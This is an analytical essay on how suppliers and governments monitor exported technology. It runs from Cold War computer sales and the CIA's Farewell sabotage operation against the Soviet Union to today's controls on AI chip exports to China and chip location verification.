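These rules left some room for cheating. Intourist had to explain further only if American officials found more than 25 per cent of a computer's running time unaccounted for, although they could act sooner if they had other grounds for suspicion. For a machine running day and night, that is about 180 hours a month. A quarter of the larger computer's capacity equalled nearly three-quarters of the smaller one's.

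Even so, the task force judged that the safeguards could be "reasonably effective" in deterring and detecting significant diversion of machine time to military work. It found no safeguard against use by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Since 1961 the KGB had received a daily machine-printed list of the tourists who had arrived the day before, and several of Intourist's deputy directors over the years had been KGB officers or agents. A faster database of travellers would help the KGB even if Intourist used it as agreed.

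The task force also warned against relying on safeguards too often. Suppose each installed computer has an independent 5 per cent chance of a significant undetected diversion. Officials might accept that risk for one computer, but with twenty, the chance of at least one such diversion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Western engineers stationed at the site would teach the customer as well as watch it. The task force expected the sale to transfer technology mainly through training, so it let IBM train only six system programmers and delayed their courses. A Pentagon advisory board had warned in 1976 that buyers absorb technology best through long and active contact with the seller, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The close contact that gave the West its best view therefore also taught the Soviets the most. The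 view was also narrow, because IBM's staff might have confirmed that nobody was designing missiles on these two computers but would have learned very little about where the Soviets did design them.

### Safeguards in practice

American officials had already approved large computers for the airline Aeroflot and for a truck plant on the Kama River, about 550 miles east of Moscow. At Kama River the supplier monitored the computer and sent the Commerce Department regular reports on its use. The reports were long printouts, and OTA had good reason to believe that officials only spot-checked them, if they analysed them at all. The United States had negotiated for the information but had not assigned enough people to read it, so Farrell and Newman's second condition, an institution able to use the access, was largely missing.

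Politics could also override the technical judgement. A computer intended for the Soviet news agency TASS had reduced capabilities, so at least some machines could be limited, but Washington cancelled the sale in protest at the treatment of Soviet dissidents. In October 1976 the Ford administration approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China on terms that fell short of the safeguards American policy had required since 1974. The secretary of state considered the sale good foreign policy, according to a memo in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). Time magazine reported that Washington blocked the sale of Control Data's $13 million Cyber 76 to the Soviets, who wanted it for a weather-forecasting programme sponsored by the United Nations.

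The Kama River plant shows that a buyer can keep to every condition and still put a civilian purchase to military use. Western firms supplied nearly $1.3 billion of equipment and engineering for the plant, the largest truck factory in the world, and about $500 million of that was American. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) estimates that this help brought the plant into operation at least five years early. Production began in 1976. At the end of 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and a Commerce Department memo dated 31 December identified Kama trucks with the Soviet forces there. Farnsworth (1980) reported in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations* that the American agreement had placed no restriction on how the Soviets used the trucks. The safeguards applied to the plant's computer, so inspectors would have found no violation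 as long as it was used only to help make trucks.

The CIA estimated that by the end of 1984 the plant had delivered 45,000 to 65,000 trucks to the Soviet armed forces, roughly a tenth of its output. Accounts differ on whether it also made other military equipment. OTA wrote in 1979 that the Soviets had altered the plant's equipment to produce military vehicles, but the CIA later judged that it had made no military vehicles except trucks, and no engines for tanks or armoured carriers. The CIA's study is more detailed and draws on six more years of evidence, so it is probably more reliable.

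Western technicians supplied some of what outsiders knew about the plant. Americans who came in October 1979 to install fire protection for the computer rooms found that the equipment had stood outdoors since the previous year, and they had to reorder 80 per cent of the electrical components. Such visits showed how badly the plant was absorbing Western machinery. The number of trucks going to the army was harder to see from the factory floor. To check its estimate, the CIA looked at the plant's rail yard, where a separately secured area held 15 to 20 per cent of the trucks, all off-road types and "probably olive drab". The declassified text omits the source, but it was probably satellite photographs, since the analysts could count the trucks but were unsure of their colour.

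The United States tested its main penalty in 1981, when it stopped all shipments of equipment and spare parts to Kama River. The embargo caused some delays. But the IBM 370 in the foundry kept running on parts from Western Europe, and managers took other parts from imported computers they were not using. Washington also barred an American firm from selling the plant an engine assembly line, but the Soviets arranged a replacement and bought another complete line from Fiat. OTA had predicted in 1979 that ending maintenance would have limited effect and that almost nobody would believe a threat to take a computer back. The penalty would have hurt more if the Europeans had joined in.

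Safeguards also covered only the machines that the West sold, not those the Soviets had copied. A Heritage Foundation study claimed that IBM 360 and 370 computers were the mainstay of the Warsaw Pact's air defences, but an IBM spokesperson told Multinational Monitor (1982) that the company knew of none there. Copies could explain both accounts, and IBM's engineers had no right to inspect them.

### McCarthy's proposal

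John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought the West could bargain with the Soviet Union because the Soviets copied Western computers. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (McCarthy, 1985) starts from the premise that a country can delay the spread of a technology but cannot keep it secret forever. Computers had made delay more valuable because copiers need each new version promptly. Makers keep correcting their products after they go on sale, and a program runs reliably only on an exact copy of the hardware it was written for. Otherwise, engineers struggle to tell whether a fault lies in the program or the machine. The Soviets had copied the IBM 360 and Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-11, and were copying Digital's newer VAX. McCarthy argued that if a failed attempt to smuggle in the latest VAX delayed them by six months,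 they would have to copy an older model and update it later.

The West could ask for something in return for ending such delays. "We can try to buy their secrets with our secrets," McCarthy wrote, and he suggested four trades. The Soviets might open more of their cities to foreigners, let Westerners visit the places that used the technology, or disclose what they produced with it. The fourth, the "grand trade", would let them buy Western technology on the same basis as Western companies, in exchange for as much access to Soviet society as Western countries gave one another. McCarthy did not expect this to happen soon.

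The smaller trades were realistic. Moscow had already accepted monitoring of the Kama River computer, and the Intourist task force found that the Soviets seemed willing to let monitoring programs run on the Intourist system too. The Kama River agreement did not cover the trucks the plant made, but a right to know what the buyer produced would have included them.

The grand trade would have required far more of the Soviet leadership. Secrecy helped its armed forces and extended well beyond them. McCarthy noted that even some criminal laws were secret. A closed state would accept such a trade only if it had no easier way to get the technology, and the Soviet Union could buy it elsewhere or steal it. OTA judged the political leverage from computers "modest and probably declining", partly because Japan was catching up and refused to attach political conditions to trade. McCarthy conceded that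 the Soviets would not trade information for anything they could readily steal, so the plan depended on stopping much of the theft first. According to OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), Bobby Ray Inman, the former NSA director, testified that Soviet bloc intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the Soviet military gains that the CIA traced to Western technology. Better terms of sale could have affected only the rest.

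Openness is also easy to withdraw. A government can close a city in a day, but a supplier can hardly repossess a computer, let alone what the buyer's engineers have learned from it. McCarthy's argument about updates is a partial answer. The Soviets would have had a reason to stay open as long as the next versions were worth more to them than renewed secrecy. They would have kept the computers already delivered either way, so those would not have affected the choice. The West would therefore have had to sell in small instalments and hold back the knowledge needed to design and make the machines, since a buyer that can develop its own next version no longer needs the supplier's.

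The Soviets also had reason to doubt that the West would keep supplying computers if they opened a city in exchange. Washington had cancelled the TASS sale over dissidents and embargoed Kama River over Afghanistan and Poland, and none of these disputes concerned how the buyers used their computers.

### Soviet visitors to the West

Trade and exchanges also let the Soviets look inside the West. A buyer has good reasons to tour factories, question engineers and send people for training, and an intelligence officer can join the group. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on technology policy, reported that about a third of the 100 members of one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

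Scientific exchanges were similarly lopsided. Members of Congress complained that most American exchange students went to the Soviet Union to study the humanities and social sciences, while the Soviets often sent established scientists to work on advanced technology. OTA noted in 1983 that Moscow chose the people it sent and screened those it let in. The National Academy of Sciences accepted that the exchanges were unbalanced but considered open scientific contact a much smaller military risk than other channels.

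McCarthy complained that companies had often given the Soviets samples in the mistaken hope of larger orders, and he wanted companies to report suspicious requests for large volumes of information. He also suggested making early samples of some new microprocessors different from the finished product, so that anyone who copied a sample would end up with an incompatible chip.

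## How did the United States tamper with technology the Soviets were stealing?

The Soviet Union often stole Western technology that it could not buy. American rules on computer sales dated from March 1974, when President Nixon approved *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). Gus Weiss, the White House official who reported on the Soviet agricultural delegation, had led the study behind it. The study found that the Soviets were short of computers and the foreign currency to buy them. Weiss expected them to spend the little currency they had on the most powerful machines, which were also the most useful for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. Sales would therefore earn American companies little and carry a large risk.

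The memorandum raised the limit for routine computer sales from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials could still approve a more powerful computer for a demonstrably peaceful use, which is why IBM could propose its monitored system for Intourist. These terms were less strict than the ban on exporting the largest computers that Weiss describes in *Duping the Soviets*, his 1996 article in the CIA's journal. The memorandum was tougher on know-how, keeping the restrictions on the means to design and produce computers and electronic components, so the Soviets could buy some finished machines but had to learn elsewhere how to make them.

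In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T within the KGB to collect Western science and technology. Its field arm, Line X, worked from KGB stations abroad. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a Soviet state committee oversaw legal purchases of technology for military use and turned to the intelligence services when legal means failed.

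Line X also exploited legal contacts. On a visit to Boeing, one Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another time, the leading scientists and managers of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip. The late request was legal, and it left the Defense Department no time to object.

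### What American officials could see

By Weiss's account, Western intelligence did not know of this apparatus. In the early 1970s American agencies had no instructions to look for technology theft and few sources, if any, who could report on it. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected an organised campaign, but intelligence officials told them there was no evidence.

The officials knew that some theft was going on. In December 1976 William Gorog, who ran the White House council on international economic policy, wrote to the director of the CIA about covert Soviet attempts to acquire embargoed goods. His letter, in a file that the CIA later released, complained that the government discovered such attempts "largely as a by-product" of other intelligence work. But neither Weiss nor Gorog could see the organisation behind the individual cases.

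Commerce Department papers in the same file show how the government found those cases. The department had opened 51 investigations into illegal exports, more than half after tips from companies in the trade. Fewer than a quarter began with information from other government agencies, including the intelligence services. Three employees reviewed 2,324 intelligence reports in a year, and the department had no systematic way to uncover deliberate diversion. Most diversions took place in Western Europe, after the goods had left the United States under a valid export licence, which identified the buyer but not where the goods ended up.

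The department's cases covered a very small part of the Soviet effort. The goods known to have been bound for communist countries were worth about $9.5 million. In the late 1970s the Soviets set aside about half a billion roubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion, for Western equipment and documents, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). That is more than a hundred times as much, although a budget and a set of court cases are not directly comparable.

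This is probably the clearest historical case of denial leading a rival to acquire technology secretly, but denial explains only part of it. Directorate T had existed for four years when Nixon signed the memorandum, and it grew while détente was expanding trade. Line X also collected things that no American government would have sold on any terms, such as documents on the radar of the F-18 fighter, which the Soviets estimated saved their engineers about five years.

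Denial mattered most for computers and the equipment to make chips. In the mid-1970s a Soviet ministry asked for technical documents on several models of the IBM 370, and the KGB was assigned to get them. One of the models was the 145, the smaller of the two computers IBM wanted to install at Intourist. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s the Soviets also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. If American companies had sold them that equipment under licence, Washington would have had a record of each sale and perhaps engineers on the factory floor. But the Soviets would also have had more of the equipment, in better working order, and training in how to use it.

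### The Farewell documents

The West regained its knowledge of Soviet technology theft through Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer. He evaluated the material that Line X sent back to Moscow, so he saw the results of the whole programme. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes how he came to spy for French intelligence. Vetrov had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970 and came home fond of France and disillusioned with Soviet life. He may also have resented his stalled career. In 1980 he contacted a French friend, an executive at the electronics company Thomson-CSF who worked with the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. Vetrov preferred the DST because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service.

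The DST had little experience of running spies in Moscow. Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell, handed over documents by exchanging shopping baskets with a French military attaché's wife at a market, and the CIA supplied a camera hidden in a pen. In July 1981 President François Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa and offered to share the material. Weiss puts it at 4,000 documents, while Oleson counts about 4,000 pages. The material identified more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and included more than 100 leads to people they had recruited.

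The documents also explained how the Soviets chose what to steal. Designers in 12 industries asked for particular Western products or documents. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, turned their requests into a list. Each entry had a priority and a budget, and the VPK assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. Some entries named the company, or even the person, that had the item. Three ministries jointly requested computer memory for a cruise missile because Soviet industry was having trouble making its own. The Pentagon published much of this in 1985 without naming Vetrov, who was probably a main source.

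Unlike any one seller's records, the VPK's list covered what Soviet weapons designers wanted from the whole of the West, how urgently they wanted it and which of their projects were in difficulty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* credits Vetrov with giving NATO its first accurate picture of what the Soviets did not have. Oleson adds that the Soviets were much further behind in computers than the CIA had thought possible. So before they had this information, Western officials had underestimated how much the Soviets stole and overestimated how advanced Soviet computing was.

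Accounts of how often the thefts succeeded seem to conflict. Weiss reports that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the Soviet agencies together met about one-third of theirs each year. Both figures could be right, because unmet requirements stayed on the list. If the agencies met a third of the outstanding requirements each year, after three years they would have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, of any one year's list. Neither source explains its figure this way, and Line X may instead have done better than the other agencies.

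### Turning the shopping list into a trap

In one early case, the Commerce Department discovered that a dummy company was buying an embargoed computer for Line X. Officials intercepted the shipping container and replaced the computer with sandbags and a rude note. This stopped the theft, but it also revealed to the KGB that the Americans had found the company.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American intelligence give Line X the products on its list, altered so that they would appear genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan approved it. The CIA ran the operation abroad and the FBI ran it at home, with help from the Defense Department. Their staff compared Vetrov's material with export licence applications and other intelligence, presumably to work out where the KGB would look for each item. American companies helped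 prepare the goods.

These goods went into covert acquisition channels, and the KGB's officers and middlemen believed they were stealing or smuggling them. The United States could therefore tamper with Soviet technology without openly selling the Soviet Union anything. Unlike Crypto AG, which had needed satisfied customers and a good reputation, this operation needed the KGB to be stealing technology, a copy of the list of products it wanted, and control over those products.

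Weiss writes that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also says flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, but does not explain who made them or how they got there. Oleson repeats a story that the president of Texas Instruments let the CIA place one of the company's chip-testing machines where the Soviets could intercept it in Rotterdam. The machine was supposed to work properly for a few months, long enough for the Soviets to trust it.

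The VPK wanted good test machines. Its list from the early 1980s included a Fairchild memory-chip tester, which the Soviets acquired and copied. Copying could make tampering more damaging, because a flaw in one sample might end up in every copy. Soviet engineers had imitated Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they put much of its part number into their own, the KR580IK80A. McCarthy's later idea of handing out incompatible sample chips would also have exploited the Soviet habit of copying.

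The Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. Part of this became public during the Cold War, when Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* relayed an Aviation Week report that the Defense Department had deliberately misstated technical data for more than two years. The data covered fast microchips, stealth technology and perhaps Reagan's missile defence programme. Because they were publicly available, they also misled Congress and American taxpayers, and four senators asked the Senate intelligence committee to investigate.

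Sabotage is harder to hide than a weak cipher, because a failed chip gives its owner a reason to investigate. But equipment in Soviet factories often failed anyway, like the components left outdoors at Kama River, and this protected the operation. According to Oleson, when stolen equipment broke down, the factory manager took the blame, and the KGB insisted that it had supplied the best the West had.

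The CIA also had to work from an ageing list. In February 1982, about a month after Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed another KGB officer to death in Moscow and wounded the woman he was having an affair with. He went to prison for the killing and was executed after the KGB later learned of his spying. The VPK was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements a year, so the American copy would have become less reliable every month after his arrest.

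### Would the plan have worked even if the Soviets discovered it?

Weiss argued to Casey that if a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets would probably become so suspicious that they would reject everything Line X had collected, including the genuine goods. He considered this a rare espionage operation that would succeed "even if compromised".

But the Soviets would have lost more by rejecting all the stolen technology than by using it all, unless a large share had been altered. Suppose a genuine stolen item saves them 10 months of research and an altered one sets them back 30 months. If one item in a hundred is altered, using them all without checking still saves an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6 months per item. The average saving falls to zero only when a quarter of the items are altered.

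The Soviets could also test what they stole. If one item in ten is altered, using everything unchecked saves an average of 6 months. A reliable test that takes one month raises this to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 months, compared with 10 months if all the goods were genuine. On these numbers, the Soviets would have kept most of the benefit of theft even after discovering the tampering. They would have lost more where a failure could be catastrophic. If a single bad item could set a programme back 990 months, altering one item in a hundred would be enough to wipe out the gains from using stolen goods unchecked.

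Nobody has published the number of altered items, but it was probably small compared with the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year. To alter even 1 per cent of the hardware, the CIA would have had to place 60 to 100 items a year. The Soviets could have trusted much of what they already had, since Line X had been collecting for more than a decade before Weiss made his proposal. But to do that they would have needed to know when the tampering began, and a single informant might not have been able to tell them.

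Weiss could reply that real organisations do not calculate like this. A KGB officer who had vouched for a faulty machine might lose his career, and might rather reject ten good machines than approve another bad one. Constant retesting and mutual blame could then harm the Soviets more than in the example. This version of his argument is stronger, and it does not depend on the Soviets throwing everything away.

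Experience with Crypto AG suggests that suspicion often has less effect than Weiss expected. Iran soon went back to buying the company's machines, and the Soviets, like Iran, had few good alternatives. Roald Sagdeev, who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, wrote that they were 15 years behind the West in computers and microelectronics. The Soviets also already had staff to examine stolen technology, including Vetrov, so they would not have had to start checking from scratch.

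The available statistics do not suggest that the Soviets had stopped trusting stolen goods, but they are weak evidence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that Soviet agencies fully met over 3,500 requirements from 1976 to 1980 and expected the total for 1981 to 1985 to exceed 5,000. Soviet ministries were also increasing their requests by about 15 per cent a year. However, the underlying data end in the early 1980s, perhaps before any altered product had failed, and the Pentagon had an interest in making the threat look large.

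It is unclear whether the Soviets found out. Weiss maintained in 1996 that they never detected the programme. If he was right, his claim about what would follow if they did was never tested. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviets, told them that the United States might be feeding them false data on the space shuttle. Oleson's source is a video documentary, so this is weak evidence against Weiss, who was closer to the operation but also had more reason to call it a complete success.

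Weiss's argument also left out the danger that discovery would have posed to Vetrov. If several faulty products matched entries on the VPK's list, the KGB might have concluded that someone had leaked the list. Vetrov was still free when Weiss made his proposal, and for some time after his arrest the KGB did not know that he was a spy. According to Oleson, the French thought the American operation was reckless and blamed the CIA for exposing Vetrov.

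### The pipeline explosion

The best-known claim about the operation is that it blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The claim comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. According to Reed, an American supplier refused to sell the Soviets software to control the pipeline, so the KGB tried to steal it from a Canadian company. The CIA learned of this from Vetrov's material and altered the software with Canadian help. It ran normally for four or five months, then changed the pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure burst the welds. Reed wrote that American satellites detected the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever observed from space, that an Air Force intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, and that Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

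Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion or software. Secrecy might explain the omissions, since he was writing for a CIA journal eight years before Reed's book came out. The Vindicator's *Book reveals sabotage by CIA* reports that Reed told reporters the CIA had approved publication of his account. But an agency can clear a manuscript because it contains no secrets, so approval does not show that the story is true.

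Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region in 1982, called the story "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he recalled a different accident that April near Tobolsk. Builders had laid a pipe through marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to absorb changes in temperature. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose out of the ground. When it cooled and shrank overnight, it snapped, and fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt. Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day while workers replaced the damaged sections, but the line that supplied Western Europe was not involved.

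Pchelintsev had been responsible for security in the region, so he had a motive to blame the builders. But his account is more specific than Reed's, because it gives a place, a cause and a city that lost its supply. Another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, confirmed that Soviet agents sought banned Western equipment but said the KGB checked its secret purchases thoroughly.

The dates also weaken Reed's account. He placed the explosion in the summer, while Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts it around Halloween. Weiss did not propose the programme until January 1982, so if the altered software ran for at least four months before causing an explosion, it cannot have caused an accident in April. An explosion by the end of August would have required the CIA to alter the software, the KGB to steal it and the Soviets to install it by about the end of April.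 That is possible but very fast for a new programme.

Later writers have mostly sided against Reed, and on the present evidence the CIA probably did not blow up the pipeline. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, found no news reports from 1982 confirming the blast, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents. A review of his book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it, and that technical experts thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time. The lack of news reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because by Pchelintsev's account the Soviets kept the Tobolsk fire secret until 2004. American satellite records could probably settle the question, but the US government has released nothing that confirms Reed's story.

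If it did, the operation was more dangerous than Weiss's argument allows. Matt Bivens, a former editor of the paper, pointed out in The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier* that the Soviets could have mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack, or traced it to America and answered with an explosion in Oklahoma or Louisiana. If the plan relied on the Soviets finding out who was responsible, it also had to account for how they might respond.

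The evidence for the rest of the damage is also thin. Weiss, who devised the plan, cites the press and books for its results rather than CIA or Soviet records. He does cite a conversation with James Fletcher, who ran NASA, for the claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a design the agency had rejected. But the KGB had also stolen genuine documents on the American shuttle, which could explain why the two looked alike. The Soviet shuttle made one flight, without a crew, in November 1988 and landed safely, but Oleson says it never flew and counts it among the operation's successes for that reason.

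### The expulsions

Western governments' action against Line X is much better documented than the sabotage. France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Vetrov's information also exposed Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had told the KGB about the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, a head of planning at the German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm. Vetrov's information led to the arrest in New York of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had spied for the Soviets for 20 years.

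The total number of expulsions is less certain. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief NATO governments, and Weiss writes that these meetings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson, citing an unpublished paper by a former National Security Council official, counts about 150 expulsions outside France and another 200 officers whom the KGB hurriedly withdrew. Weiss believed that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed as a result, just as the Soviet military most needed them. This is plausible, since an intelligence service cannot quickly replace hundreds of experienced officers, but it is again a participant's judgement.

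Line X had to keep operating to collect the altered goods, so the FBI and its allies could not expel its officers without closing the route by which those goods reached the Soviet Union. Oleson reports that the Americans chose to tamper first, and that Weiss later told the director of the FBI that he could act against Line X's sources.

The Soviets still had ways to get Western technology after the expulsions. About half of Line X's material had come from Eastern European intelligence services, especially those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose officers the Americans watched less closely. The KGB could also send new people to the West, and Vetrov was no longer there to identify them.

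## What do suppliers see of China's AI development today?

China's AI industry uses Western technology far more openly than the Soviet weapons industry did. Chinese companies train models on American chips, make chips with Dutch machines and rent computing power abroad, and some people in China use American AI models despite bans. A supplier's view depends on what it sells, and governments usually know less than the suppliers do. A toolmaker can estimate how many chips a factory could produce, while an AI developer can read what its users type.

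### Chipmaking tools

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, Reuters reported in 2020. After American pressure, it did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine. But Chinese plants have bought many of ASML's older models, which its engineers install and repair. Washington has tried to restrict ASML's servicing work in China.

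This work helps ASML judge how much a plant could produce. For example, a plant with 10 machines that each print 250 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day can finish at most 1,000 wafers a day if every wafer has to go through a machine 50 times (10 × 250 × 20 / 50 = 1,000). ASML knows how many machines it delivered and how fast they are, and its engineers can see on repair visits how heavily the plant uses them. It is less likely to know how many of the finished chips work, or whether they are for phones or AI. The Dutch government learns who is buying a machine if ASML has to apply for an export licence, but it learns what the engineers see on later visits only if someone reports it.

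A Dutch book published in 2025, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The Most Important Machine in the World"), claims that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China. DIGITIMES's *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* treats the affair as a test of whether a chip supplier can stay neutral. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies the claim, calling any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". ASML would have good reason to deny the offer whether or not it had made one, because Chinese plants would be reluctant to admit engineers they took for informants. The dispute is only about whether ASML offered to pass on what its engineers saw, since they would see the same things on a repair visit either way.

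ASML also says that it tracks every EUV machine. That statement became important in 2026, when a US claim that one might be in China led to a dispute. ASML could plausibly track every working machine, because it has delivered only a few hundred, to a handful of chipmakers, and each one weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular parts and maintenance. Spare parts or a dismantled retired machine would be harder to track.

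A company that manufactures chips for other firms can be wrong about who its customer is, even when it has the full design. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, receives the complete layout of every chip it produces. Yet Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### Chip sales

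Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD know what their direct customers order, but many of those customers resell the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the main routes. Some users buy from Nvidia itself, some buy complete servers from builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and some buy through a few large distributors, which mostly supply small resellers around the world. Each resale adds another company that Nvidia has to rely on to know who has the chips.

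Nvidia also has limited legal reason to find out. It is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, tells exporters to inquire when they notice warning signs and not to deliberately avoid information. A company that notices nothing suspicious does not have to inquire further.

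The public sees much less than Nvidia does. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 shows $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, and $23.7 billion from Singapore. The report assigns revenue by the customer's billing address and puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue. Most of the chips billed to Singapore therefore went elsewhere, but the report does not show where. AMD disclosed that it sold about $390 million of its MI308 AI chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, but did not name the buyers.

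Export licences give the government more detail. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing case by case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the seller must identify and document the downstream users, prevent resale and disclose anyone who might use the chips remotely. BIS also requires the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that the United States can collect a 25 per cent tariff. This detour should also leave an American export record of each shipment. Exporters file these records electronically before goods leave the country, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can consult them, but the public cannot.

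These records describe the chips at the time of export. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the records add up past shipments and do not show what is in a data centre now. BIS requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but its ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventories. Finding out how a buyer in China uses the chips is harder still. Tang and Tran call this structurally very difficult, because chips can move after they arrive, shell companies can hide the real user, and China deliberately combines civilian and military research.

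BIS could send inspectors, but a smuggler can prepare for them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's law firm. BIS also has few people and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. The United States was similarly short of staff for the computer reports from Kama River.

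### How to check where a chip is

Location verification means using technical methods to check which country a chip is in after its sale. GPS is a poor choice because satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked those signals with about $200 of equipment. Timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message is more promising.

The method works because nothing can travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

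maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check on a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler might replace the fibre-optic cable with a radio link, which can carry signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The chip could then be up to 900 kilometres away, which still rules out Hainan.

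The server also has to verify that the right chip answered, since otherwise any computer in Malaysia could reply for it. Modern AI chips can sign the answer with a secret key stored inside them. If the chip is in China, a relay in Malaysia does not help, because the message still has to go to China for the signature and come back.

A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. The round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds instead of 75, so the chip could seem much further away than it is. When IAPS tested the stricter version of the method, which allows for signals at the full speed of light, it estimated that perhaps more than half of honest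 checks would fail because the answer came too late.

An owner can also delay answers deliberately. In 2010, researchers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres by delaying messages to some servers more than others, and had a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Such delays matter most near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer in under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

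Tang and Tran report that the method was precise to within a few hundred miles in early demonstrations, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Both could be right, because precision depends on how many trusted servers are nearby and how direct the connections are. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond. Even so, BIS could use the checks to decide where to send its few inspectors, starting with chips that stop responding or respond much more slowly than before.

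### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that can estimate where its chips are. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers would give a sense of its location, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software also helps data centres manage large numbers of GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, installation was optional, and the company stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches.

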